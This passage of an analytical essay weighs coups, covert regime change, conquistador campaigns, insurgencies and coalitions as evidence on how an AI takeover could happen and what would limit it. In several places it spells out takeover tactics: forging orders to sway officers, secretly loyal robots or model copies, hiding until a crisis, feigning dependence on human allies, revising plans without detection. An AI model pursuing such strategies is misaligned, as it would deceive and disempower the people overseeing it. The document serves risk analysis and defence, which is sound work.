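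A system in that position would do better to threaten people, or to wait until machines could do the work, than to kill them. That incentive would not protect people from a system that misjudged how long it could last or did not care whether it survived. Such a system might kill a very large number of people and then stop running, leaving the survivors in control of what was left.

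## Are coups and conquests by small forces a closer match than wars between states?

Coups and conquests by small forces resemble an AI takeover more closely than most wars between states do. The winners started with few resources, often from inside the system they took over, and got other people to do most of the work. But these cases are better evidence about how a takeover could happen than about how likely one is, because plotters act only when they think their chances are good and conquests become famous by succeeding.

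### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, built a list of coups that many researchers now use. They count any illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive, and treat it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

They found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. Attempts have become rarer since the mid-1960s, but 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. A later version of the data, which *Coups and Regimes* summarises, has 491 attempts and almost the same overall success rate. In Africa, 11 of the 16 attempts from 2020 to December 2025 succeeded, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*.

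Coup plotters usually control far less than the government does, yet they win about half the time. The weaker side in a bilateral war wins less often, between a fifth and a third of the time by the better measures of strength. It would still be a mistake to give AI systems the same odds as coup plotters.

One reason is that plotters call off attempts they expect to fail, and governments foil others before they begin. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026, so the success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Undiscovered plots can't be counted, but including them would lower the rate further. For AI systems, the equivalent of a foiled plot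 might be a safety test that exposed a model's aims before it acted.

Coups also happen mostly where governments are fragile. Africa and the Americas had more than two-thirds of the attempts on Powell and Thyne's list, while Europe had 12 in 61 years, four of which succeeded. An AI system trying to take over the United States or China would face much stronger institutions than most coup plotters have faced.

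Holding office for seven days is also much less than gaining lasting control over humanity's future. Even a coup leader who rules for decades controls only one country and eventually dies, whereas an AI system need not die.

### Why a minority of the army can win

Singh's *Seizing Power* explains how a few soldiers can defeat a government that commands a whole army. It draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do whatever the other officers are doing. Few of them want to shoot their comrades or end up on the losing side, so they support whoever they expect to win. Singh rejects the idea that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

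Suppose an officer would lose 9 units by joining a coup if it failed, and 1 unit by staying loyal if it succeeded. Joining is then better only if the officer thinks the coup is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. The plotters therefore have to look as if they have already won. They seize the radio station and announce that the senior commanders are with them, and every hour without open resistance makes this claim more believable.

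In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan 2025), Davidson, who studies AI-assisted coups at the research institute Forethought, described another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Senior officers are better placed to do this, and Singh found that they succeed more often than junior officers.

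False beliefs can also defeat a coup. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence and cancelled their attack on the parliament.

In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) accepts the general theory but thinks Singh takes it too far. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and seemed to be gaining support until the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush them. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, as Singh would have recommended, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing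 Seizing Power* adds that one of Singh's cases ended when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

Even with these limits, Singh's account applies to AI better than most findings about war do. A coup requires officers to hold a false belief about each other for perhaps a day. It doesn't require anyone to change their political opinions, which matters because experiments on persuasion have found that such changes mostly fade. An AI system that could forge orders and voices, or interfere with the channels officers use to check what others are doing, might be very good at creating that false belief. Defenders could prepare by refusing to act on orders they had not confirmed in person.

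Officers who give in to a general usually expect to keep their jobs under a new human government. They might be much less willing to give in to an AI system, so it would probably need a human to act as the leader.

### Coups with help from AI

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied how a small group of people could use AI to seize power. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but executive coups less well. In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 power grabs by sitting leaders, so their success rate does not cover executive coups.

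Powerful AI would make such a leader better at planning and political manoeuvring, if the leader could keep it from opponents. It could also replace the people whose cooperation a leader needs. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. But military robots might simply obey the president, and Davidson thinks programming them to do so might be legal under current law.

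Davidson suggests that the leader could take over if only a tenth of the robots were secretly loyal and the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's theory applied to machines, because the minority takes over while the majority fails to act.

Automation could also remove a problem that leaders face after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country. A government that could replace uncooperative officials and workers with AI would have less reason to give up power.

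An AI plot might also be easier to keep secret. Human plotters have to recruit accomplices, any of whom might inform on them. If a plot needs 20 recruits and each has a 5 per cent chance of informing, it has a 36 per cent chance of staying secret. A thousand copies of an AI model with the same hidden loyalty would not need to recruit each other. But inspectors who found the loyalty in one copy would know to look for it in the others.

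Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how one might happen. It would also not be an AI takeover if the human leader stayed in charge. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, argues that the leader might lose control, because someone who relied on AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the human coup would already have completed most of the steps in the AI's takeover.

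### Covert regime change

An AI system that hid its role and worked through human agents would have a lot in common with a foreign intelligence service. In *Covert Regime Change*, a study of American attempts to replace foreign governments, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke argues that states seldom go to war to overthrow their enemies, because they can try to assassinate a leader, sponsor a coup or secretly help dissidents instead. According to *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of the book, the United States made 70 such attempts between 1947 and 1989. Of these, 64 were covert and six were overt, so a list of wars would leave out nearly all of them.

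According to SoBrief's summary of the book *Covert Regime Change*, the covert attempts replaced the target government 39 per cent of the time (about 25 of 64), compared with 66 per cent for the overt ones (about four of six). One more or one fewer overt success would have changed the overt rate to 83 or 50 per cent, so the comparison is weak. The covert rate is based on more cases, but the operations that succeeded easily tended to be against weak states, such as Guatemala and the Dominican Republic.

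Most of the covert operations did not even stay secret, as Preble notes in another review. Some of the failures may have had causes an AI system could avoid. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that the operations kept failing partly because of how American agencies planned them together, and a single AI system would have no rival agencies to consult.

In other respects the United States was in an easier position than an AI system might be. It was the richest country in the world, and exposure of an operation would embarrass it but not threaten its survival. An AI system might have less money to spend, and its developers could shut it down if they caught it. It would therefore have reason to attempt less and to wait for better odds, so its success rate could be higher or lower than 39 per cent. Controlling a new government is also harder than replacing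 the old one, as the United States found in Yugoslavia.

### Wars between very unequal sides

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) presents a theory about wars in which one side has roughly ten times the other's strength in troops and population. A side can fight directly, by attacking the enemy's armed forces, or indirectly, by attacking the enemy's will to continue, as in guerrilla warfare or brutality against civilians. The theory predicts that the weaker side will do much better if the two sides choose opposite approaches. The paper introduces the theory with Muhammad Ali's 1974 win over the harder-hitting George Foreman, in which Ali leaned on the ropes and let Foreman exhaust himself punching.

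A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) gives the results from Arreguín-Toft's later book, which covers 1800 to 2003:

| | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The difference is large, but the lower row is based on only 22 wars, 14 of them victories, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent. Weaker sides also tend to choose guerrilla warfare where they have mountains or jungle to hide in and villagers willing to feed them, so some of their success may be due to those conditions rather than the strategy.

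In this theory, the weaker side wins much as North Vietnam did, by outlasting an enemy that can safely withdraw, but humanity would have nowhere to withdraw to. The finding might be more relevant to people resisting AI systems that had already taken over, though those systems would not face pressure from voters tired of the fighting.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Guerrillas usually win by avoiding defeat until their opponent gives up, whereas the conquistadors took over societies much larger than their own forces. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from three early sixteenth-century campaigns that modest advantages in technology and cunning can be enough for such a takeover.

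Hernán Cortés marched inland from the Mexican coast in 1519, fighting some of the peoples he met and allying with others who resented Aztec rule. The Aztec emperor let him into the capital, Tenochtitlan, and Cortés took him hostage. A Spanish governor sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Spaniards suffered heavy losses when the people of Tenochtitlan drove them out in mid-1520. Cortés returned the next year and captured the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of his army.

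Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He arranged to meet the emperor, Atahualpa, ambushed his retinue and spent months giving orders through him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

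The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 European soldiers. By 1513 he had captured enough ports around the Indian Ocean to control much of its trade, although some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks three such successes from the same part of Europe within a few decades are too many to attribute to luck or individual genius. He thinks the conquerors were more cunning because of their experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts along the African coast for about a century. Their victims had never dealt with such invaders and often misjudged what the invaders would dare to do.

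The conquistadors won without being united. Cortés was defying his superiors, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves before the conquest was complete. Kokotajlo concludes that AI systems might take over even if they compete with each other. He suggests the conflict might look like humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, with the advisers somehow ending up in charge.

These campaigns resemble an AI takeover in their use of surprise, deception and local allies. They are a weaker match on experience, because no AI system has ever taken over a country. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that. The conquests are not evidence for this, because nothing suggests that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. However, an AI system trained on centuries of written history would know far more about past conquests than Cortés did.

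### Smallpox and divided empires

Critics, including Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and soon killed the new Aztec emperor. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war that he exploited. Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century. Africans had more immunity to Old World diseases, and malaria killed many Europeans who tried to go inland.

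Even if disease had killed nine-tenths of an empire with 10,000 times the conquistadors' numbers, the survivors would still have outnumbered them 1,000 to one. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its commanders, its harvest and its ability to organise, so its strength could fall by much more than nine-tenths. The death toll at the time of the conquests was probably well below nine-tenths, since later epidemics added to it.

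The timing of smallpox in Mexico gives each side some support. Cortés had taken an emperor hostage and won his most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, before the disease broke out, so it cannot explain these early successes. But the Aztecs had just driven him out of Tenochtitlan when the epidemic struck the city, and he captured it only afterwards. Without smallpox, he might have failed to conquer Mexico.

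Disease also killed many of Cortés's allies, and plague alone does not usually let outsiders conquer a society. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but it did not let small foreign bands take over their kingdoms. Cortés needed the divisions within Mexico at least as much as he needed his cannon. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons to want them gone.

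In response to the criticism, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then dropped the limit after reading three long history books. The limited version seems easier to defend. The limit also does little to weaken the case about AI, because an AI system could wait for a crisis or cause one, and humanity is divided even in quiet times.

Kokotajlo's best reply to the objection about disease is that Afonso had no help from plague or civil war, but Afonso only captured ports. The cases in which a small force brought down an empire all involved epidemics and internal enemies. So none of Kokotajlo's three cases shows that modest advantages in technology and cunning were enough by themselves to bring down an empire.

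### How large the European advantage was

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had little military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa before the industrial age. In the same period, the Ottomans conquered much of south-eastern Europe. The large, drilled armies that historians often credit with Europe's rise mostly stayed in Europe, while small bands of adventurers and trading companies did the fighting overseas. Sharman argues that Portugal succeeded in large part because the great Asian empires cared about land and left the sea to others. The Portuguese also took care to defer to rulers they could not beat.

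The technological gap was larger in the Americas, where the native peoples had no horses, steel swords or steel armour. Some military historians consider it overwhelming, since a few dozen horsemen could scatter infantry who had never faced a cavalry charge. If they are right, Mexico and Peru are poor evidence that a small technological lead is enough for a small force to conquer a state.

Kokotajlo says his conclusion would be even stronger if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, because AI systems would then need less of an advantage too. That follows only if nothing else unusual helped the conquerors. If epidemics decided the outcome in America, an AI system would need something equally destructive. If the Portuguese succeeded by taking what powerful rulers did not want, an AI system might gain control of things that people fail to guard. That would give it a foothold but not a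 takeover. Such footholds can grow, as the East India Company's did, though the company took more than 150 years to become a ruler.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors had few failures and denies that he chose his cases for their success. He had two cases, predicted that he would find a third from around the same time, and found Afonso the same morning. The prediction was a reasonable test of whether other successes existed, but someone who searches for successful conquests will not come across the expeditions that failed.

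There were quite a few of those. This table adds three other Spanish expeditions to the two famous ones:

| Leader and destination | Men | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | about 110 | Maya warriors killed about half, and he died of his wounds |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519 | about 500 | Conquered the Aztec empire |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | about 300 marched inland | Four reached Mexico |
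| Pizarro, Peru, 1532 | 168 | Conquered the centre of the Inca empire |
| De Soto, Florida and beyond, 1539 | about 600 | He died, and about half of his men returned with nothing |

Narváez had earlier led the force sent to arrest Cortés. The Portuguese also failed to take Aden when Afonso attacked it in 1513, and Chinese ships drove a Portuguese fleet from the south coast of China in 1521. There seems to be no complete count of such expeditions, so nobody can give a reliable success rate.

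A single success refutes the claim that a small force can never take over a large society, however the example was found. Kokotajlo was partly answering people who thought an AI system would need godlike technology to take over. But a forecaster cannot tell from a list of successes whether such attempts work one time in two or one time in fifty.

The failures also suggest that small forces do better against centralised states. Cortés and Pizarro attacked centralised empires, where capturing the ruler and the capital gave them a government that people were used to obeying. The Maya of Yucatán had many small states and no single ruler to capture. The Spaniards needed about 20 years to control the north of the peninsula, and the last independent Maya kingdom in the region held out until 1697. Politically, humanity is more like Yucatán, with about 200 governments and no leader whose capture would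 give an attacker control of them all. Computing is more centralised, since a few companies run a large share of the world's data centres.

A low success rate could add up to a large risk if AI systems were able to keep trying. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one takeover. This calculation assumes that defenders learn nothing from earlier attempts. The Incas seem to have known nothing about how Cortés had captured an emperor, so Pizarro could capture theirs the same way. Governments today would probably hear about a failed AI takeover and prepare for the next attempt.

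Recent research suggests that plotters and governments both learn from earlier coups. Ben Hammou and Powell, writing for allAfrica, argue that plotters watch foreign coups closely and copy them when the rewards look good and they have the means. Officers in Iraq followed the example of Egypt's 1952 coup only six years later, after Egypt's leader had become a hero across the region. The governments of Jordan and Saudi Arabia also watched Egypt and foiled several similar plots. Singh doubts that coups spread in this way and thinks plotters learn more from their own country's history.

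### Rulers who needed subjects

Like the East India Company, coup leaders and conquistadors still needed other people after they had won. The Spaniards, for example, wanted workers for their mines and fields. Potential allies therefore had a reason to join, since they could expect a place in the new order. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés because they hoped to gain from an Aztec defeat, though the Spaniards later broke treaties with their native allies.

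An AI system that could manage without people once in power would find it easier to rule, but harder to recruit anyone who understood this. It would have a strong reason to seem dependent on its allies for as long as it needed them. While it did, they could stop it by withdrawing their help, if they realised what they were helping it to do.

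## Which limits seen in wars would still apply to AI systems?

Armies run short of supplies, conquered people resist, other states join forces against a conqueror, plans go wrong, and few victories are final. AI systems would face versions of all five limits, especially if they fought openly. The limits would be weaker if AI systems gained control by persuading people or making them economically dependent. Several would weaken at the same time if AI systems learned to run power stations and chip factories without people.

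### Chips, electricity and repair work

A shortage of one essential input can cripple an armed force that is otherwise well supplied. In April 1944, Germany's synthetic fuel plants made about 175,000 tons of aviation fuel. Allied bombers attacked the plants that spring and summer, and output fell to about 5,000 tons in September. German factories built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year of the war, but the air force did not have enough fuel to fly them all or to train new pilots.

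An essay on the AI Impacts blog argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would also doom itself, because AI systems need chips, electricity and people to repair things. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, calls systems without this weakness "self-sufficient AI". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra explains that they would have mines, factories, chip plants and enough robots to run them all. If a plague killed every human, they could keep their machines working and continue to grow in number. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that such systems will exist within five to ten years.

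Robots cannot yet do most of this work. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Yu (2026) in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments have quadrupled in 2026, but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. The International Federation of Robotics, perhaps using a stricter definition, counted only 7,000 sales in 2025 and expected 9,000 in all of 2026, according to Geekweek's *Rekord sprzedaży humanoidalnych maszyn. Roboty na każdą kieszeń*. Factories install about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots a year, but most of those repeat a few movements in one place.

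The number of robots could still grow quickly. Suppose 50,000 humanoid robots were doing useful work, which is probably far more than today. After five years, there would be 1.6 million if that number doubled every year, or 51 million if it quadrupled. The world has more than three billion human workers, but AI systems would not have to replace all of them, because AI systems don't need services such as restaurants and hairdressers.

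A forum essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, estimates that robots could build the necessary industry in about a year by first building more robots. That seems fast, since the main difficulty it identifies is chip factories, and people usually need several years to build one. According to the essay, the robots' industry would probably also have to grow to about the size of today's world economy, which would be hard to hide.

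People can limit AI's supplies without fighting. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. A campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, heavy spending failed to win over voters who were worried about their electricity bills.

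The measures are fairly modest. Mother Jones describes them as bans and halts to construction, but The National Law Review found that many were narrower. Some apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* also expect some developers to move to other states, and doubt that demand for AI computing will fall. So the votes are good evidence that people will restrict AI's supplies when they see harm to themselves, but weak evidence that they could cut off AI systems already running their hospitals and banks.

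The need for supplies would limit AI systems most in a battle, which uses up equipment quickly, or after a biological attack, which would kill the people who keep the power on. Hacking requires much less equipment, although it requires working networks. An AI system that relied on persuasion could get people to supply it willingly. If people came to depend on AI systems economically, they could cut off the supplies at first, but they would lose that power as machines took over the work.

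### Holding what is seized

An AI system with secure supplies would still have to control the people it had defeated, which states have often failed to do. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein examined 26 cases since 1815 in which a state took military control of foreign territory without claiming to own it. He judged that only seven of these occupations had succeeded.

Edelstein's article "Occupational Hazards", which covers 24 occupations, helps explain why occupations fail. They generally succeed only if they last a long time, but the longer they last, the more likely they are to provoke nationalist resistance. Voters in the occupying country also tend to lose patience, according to the Cato Institute's summary of Edelstein's book of the same title.

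Insurgents have become harder to defeat since the nineteenth century. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) lists 286 guerrilla wars between 1800 and 2005. Great powers defeated the insurgents in 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War, but in only 40 per cent afterwards. For other states, the rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent. Some of the remaining wars ended in a compromise rather than a victory for the insurgents.

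Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation for the decline in states' success against insurgents. Nineteenth-century armies bought or stole much of their food from local people, so soldiers learned the language and found out who hated whom. Modern armies bring their own supplies and travel in vehicles, so they suffer from "information starvation". They struggle to tell an insurgent from a farmer, and they create new enemies when they punish the wrong person. States also did worse if they were foreign occupiers or the insurgents had outside help, while mountains and forests made no clear difference. Mechanisation may not explain the whole decline, since colonial governments also had willing local collaborators and faced less pressure to withdraw.

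An army of drones would be more mechanised than any army in history, but it might not lack information, because AI systems could read messages, watch through cameras and work out who was meeting whom. People could leave their phones at home to avoid this, but organising a large rebellion without any electronic communication is difficult.

AI systems that controlled the whole world would have two other advantages over past occupiers. No voters would demand a withdrawal, and rebels would have no foreign supporters. The French Resistance got weapons, money and radios from Britain, while rebels against a worldwide AI government would have to make or steal their own. But an AI government would be foreign to everyone, so it might provoke resistance even in places that had never rebelled against a human ruler.

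How much control AI systems would need depends on what they wanted from people. If they needed workers, they would have to govern people every day, much as an occupier does. If they were self-sufficient, they could guard their mines, factories and power stations and let people live as they liked elsewhere. This would be much easier than running an occupation, and people would still have lost control of the future.

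Resistance would be most likely after a battle, a cyber attack or a biological attack, because people would know they had an enemy. They would have less reason to resist AI systems that had won their trust or supplied their food. That could change if people tried to take back control and found they couldn't.

### Coalitions against a rising power

A conqueror may also have to fight countries it has not yet attacked. Between 1792 and 1815, European states formed seven coalitions against France. The first five failed, partly because members made separate peace deals or lost before their allies could help. The sixth and seventh defeated Napoleon.

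A state deciding whether to join a coalition against an aggressor may fear that it will be the next victim, but it would also like other states to do the fighting. Its decision also depends on how dangerous the aggressor is to fight. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, more than 30 countries joined the United States in a coalition to drive it out. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, points out that countries did not do the same for Ukraine. Many sent weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, but fighting Russia would be more dangerous because it is far more powerful than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons.

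A coalition against an AI system would have the best chance early on, while the system was still weak, but governments might then see little reason to take risks. Once the danger was obvious, some governments might think the system too dangerous to fight.

States sometimes help a strong power instead of opposing it. Italy and Hungary joined Germany in the Second World War because they hoped to share its gains. Rivals can also divide a weaker country between them, as Austria, Prussia and Russia did with Poland between 1772 and 1795. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to disappear. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer state first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Humanity could be in a similar position if rival AI systems each feared that the other would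 seize the world's factories and data centres.

Barnett expects many AI systems to compete, which would give people possible allies against the most powerful one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, similarly expects a "tangled bank" of specialised systems, because being good at some tasks makes it harder to be good at others. But Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they worked together.

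The allies' choices can determine which side has more computing power. Suppose one AI system controls 30 per cent of the world's total and five others control 14 per cent each, or 70 per cent together. If two of the five stay neutral, the other three still have 42 per cent, more than the leader. If those two join the leader instead, its side has 58 per cent.

AI systems might find it easier than governments to make reliable agreements. Copies of one model may share the same aims, and different systems might be able to inspect each other's code for hidden plans, whereas no government can inspect another's intentions this way. But human governments could offer computing time or legal protection to any system that reported a plot. A system that doubted its partners would then have a reason to report them first.

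An AI system could also keep a coalition from forming against it by staying hidden. Napoleon could not march an army across Europe unnoticed, but a hacker can hide or make an attack look like someone else's work, and governments may be unsure at first whether an epidemic is natural. If an AI system gained influence through persuasion or economic dependence, governments may have no clear moment at which to unite against it.

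### Friction and the limits of planning

In 1941 a British official, David Butt, compared bomber crews' reports with photographs taken from their aircraft. Only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Most of the others did not know they had missed. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the errors, delays and accidents that make simple tasks difficult in war.

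AI can add new kinds of friction. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) describes a RAND war game in which human players withdrew forces to calm a crisis, and the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as a chance to gain an advantage. The paper also mentions researchers who put tape on a stop sign so that a driverless car read it as a 45 mph speed limit. These systems were much weaker than today's, but better systems will still have opponents who try to deceive them.

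Wars are also hard to practise for. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI has succeeded in business because companies have plenty of data and stable rules, while wars are rare and unpredictable. The article cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on missile defence in the 1980s and argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a real attack. Programmers sometimes flew out to navy ships to fix software, but a nuclear missile attack would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs. An AI system planning a takeover would have a similar problem, because it could rehearse parts of the plan but not the reaction of the whole world.

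In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel uses games to argue that intelligence cannot make up for a bad enough position. An ordinary chess player with a full set of pieces could beat a superintelligent one that had only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game where players gather resources and build armies, Hoel thinks great human players would consistently beat an AI system that started 30 seconds late. He compares an AI system that tried to conquer the world to a player who starts with one unit against an opponent whose bases cover the map. He also asks how a system that cannot predict next week's weather could conquer the world.

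The examples are convincing about extreme disadvantages, but they don't show how large a disadvantage has to be to outweigh greater skill. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight. The comparison with StarCraft also assumes that both sides know the game has begun, but an AI system could gather resources for years while people still thought of it as a useful product.

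Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that planning is limited because the world is chaotic, so beyond some point even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb. If a small error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000.

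Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be much better at tasks such as engineering, where people can check the result, than at leading a company or country for years. They cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. The heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors 1.2, although the company heads earned about three times as much. This is some evidence that leadership depends on more than test scores. But the scores cover only the range of human ability, and a company may choose its leader for reasons such as experience or family connections.

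The more important part of Barak and Edelman's argument is that people facing a scheming AI system would have AI tools of their own for writing software, finding security flaws and analysing evidence. They think a system with long-term plans would have little advantage over people with such tools. This depends on the tools being reliable. If the systems that people used to search for a plot were part of it, people might be worse off than if they had no help.

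One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective replied that a good plan does not require a weather forecast if it works in any weather. An AI system could also make short plans, observe what happened and revise them. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working:

- If the system cannot correct its mistakes, it completes the plan 35 per cent of the time.
- If it notices each failure and can try that step once more, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.
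- If half of the first failures alert people, who then stop the system, it succeeds about 57 per cent of the time.

A system that revises its plans quickly could therefore avoid much of the friction, but only if it can fail without revealing itself. It also needs information, some of which takes time to arrive however fast the system thinks. It can find out within seconds whether a password works, but may have to wait months to learn whether a factory can make a new chip.

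Friction would vary by route. Hacking and persuasion allow trial and error, since a hacker can practise on a copy of the target's software and a chatbot can try an argument on thousands of people. Someone who releases a disease cannot call it back to correct a mistake, and in a battle the other side is trying to cause mistakes. Economic dependence might not require a plan, in which case friction would do little to stop it.

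### Why victories are often incomplete

Even a plan that works may not give the winner lasting control. About 31 per cent of high-intensity wars between states end in a stalemate under a ceasefire, according to CSIS's *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*. Winners also often stop short of taking control. In 1991, for example, the coalition that freed Kuwait left Saddam Hussein in power in Iraq.

Fazal studies the most complete kind of defeat, which she calls state death. A state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. According to Kinstler's *איך מדינות מתות* (2026), Fazal counts 207 states since 1816 in her book, of which 66 had died by 2000, most of them violently. In her article on conquest, Fazal writes that between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently. Violent state death almost stopped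 after 1945.

About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and nationalist resistance was an important predictor of their return. If a quarter of states died violently and half of those returned, about one state in eight died violently and did not return. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different periods.

Fazal's earlier study found that a state's power was only weakly related to its survival, while being a buffer state made survival much less likely. Starting with more resources than AI systems therefore may not ensure that humanity survives as an independent power.

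Most states that win wars don't take over the defeated country. They may already have what they wanted, or may decide that an occupation would cost too much. Fazal attributes the decline of conquest since 1945 largely to a norm against taking other countries' territory, which the United States helped to enforce. Trade also gave countries a cheaper way to get resources. But the norm protects borders more than self-government. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no land. An AI system that ruled through human politicians could also leave every border in place, and it might never cause a state death by Fazal's formal definition.

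Crisher (2021), in *Territorial wars and absolute outcomes*, argues that complete victories, in which the winner destroys a state or replaces its government, are most likely when two conditions hold. The winner must be much stronger than the loser, so that it can impose such an outcome, and it must doubt that the loser will keep any promise to leave it in peace.

A conflict between humanity and a much stronger AI system could meet both conditions. People might promise never to attack the system again, but their children could break the promise, or someone could build a rival AI system. If the AI system won, it would therefore have a reason to take away people's ability to make advanced chips. It could do this without killing everyone, but people would no longer be free to choose their own future.

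An AI system might also have reasons to stop short of conquest. The reader of The Intrinsic Perspective who made the point about the weather also argued that staying alive is much easier than conquering the world, and that ruling it would bring an AI system few benefits. A system that wanted only to survive might accept a safe place to run and a guarantee that nobody would turn it off. A system would be less likely to accept such an offer if it wanted as many resources as possible or could not trust the guarantee.

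A crushing defeat restrains a state only temporarily. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) finds that states that lost their independence or their government were less likely to use force afterwards and tended to direct later disputes at countries other than the victor. According to the study, the peaceful period should be short, because defeated states eventually recover their strength.

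An AI system might be better than a human government at preventing such a recovery. Human victors elect new leaders, lose interest or go home, but an AI system could keep watching for centuries. It would have to keep the same aims as it changed and make sure its successors shared them, or people might get another chance to recover.

How people could recover would depend on the route AI systems took. People who lost a battle could rebuild an army if the winner let them keep their factories. Engineers can repair networks after a cyber attack, and survivors of a biological attack may live where the attacker cannot reach them. People who were persuaded can change their minds, although by then they may have given away the power to act. Economic dependence could be the hardest to reverse, because people might no longer know how to do the work themselves.

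### The five limits on each route

Self-sufficiency would weaken more of these limits than any other capability would. Self-sufficient AI systems would not need human supplies or workers, and they would have less to lose from a complete victory. Their plans could still go wrong, and rival systems could still join forces against them. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each limit would restrict AI systems that still lacked the capability in the last column.

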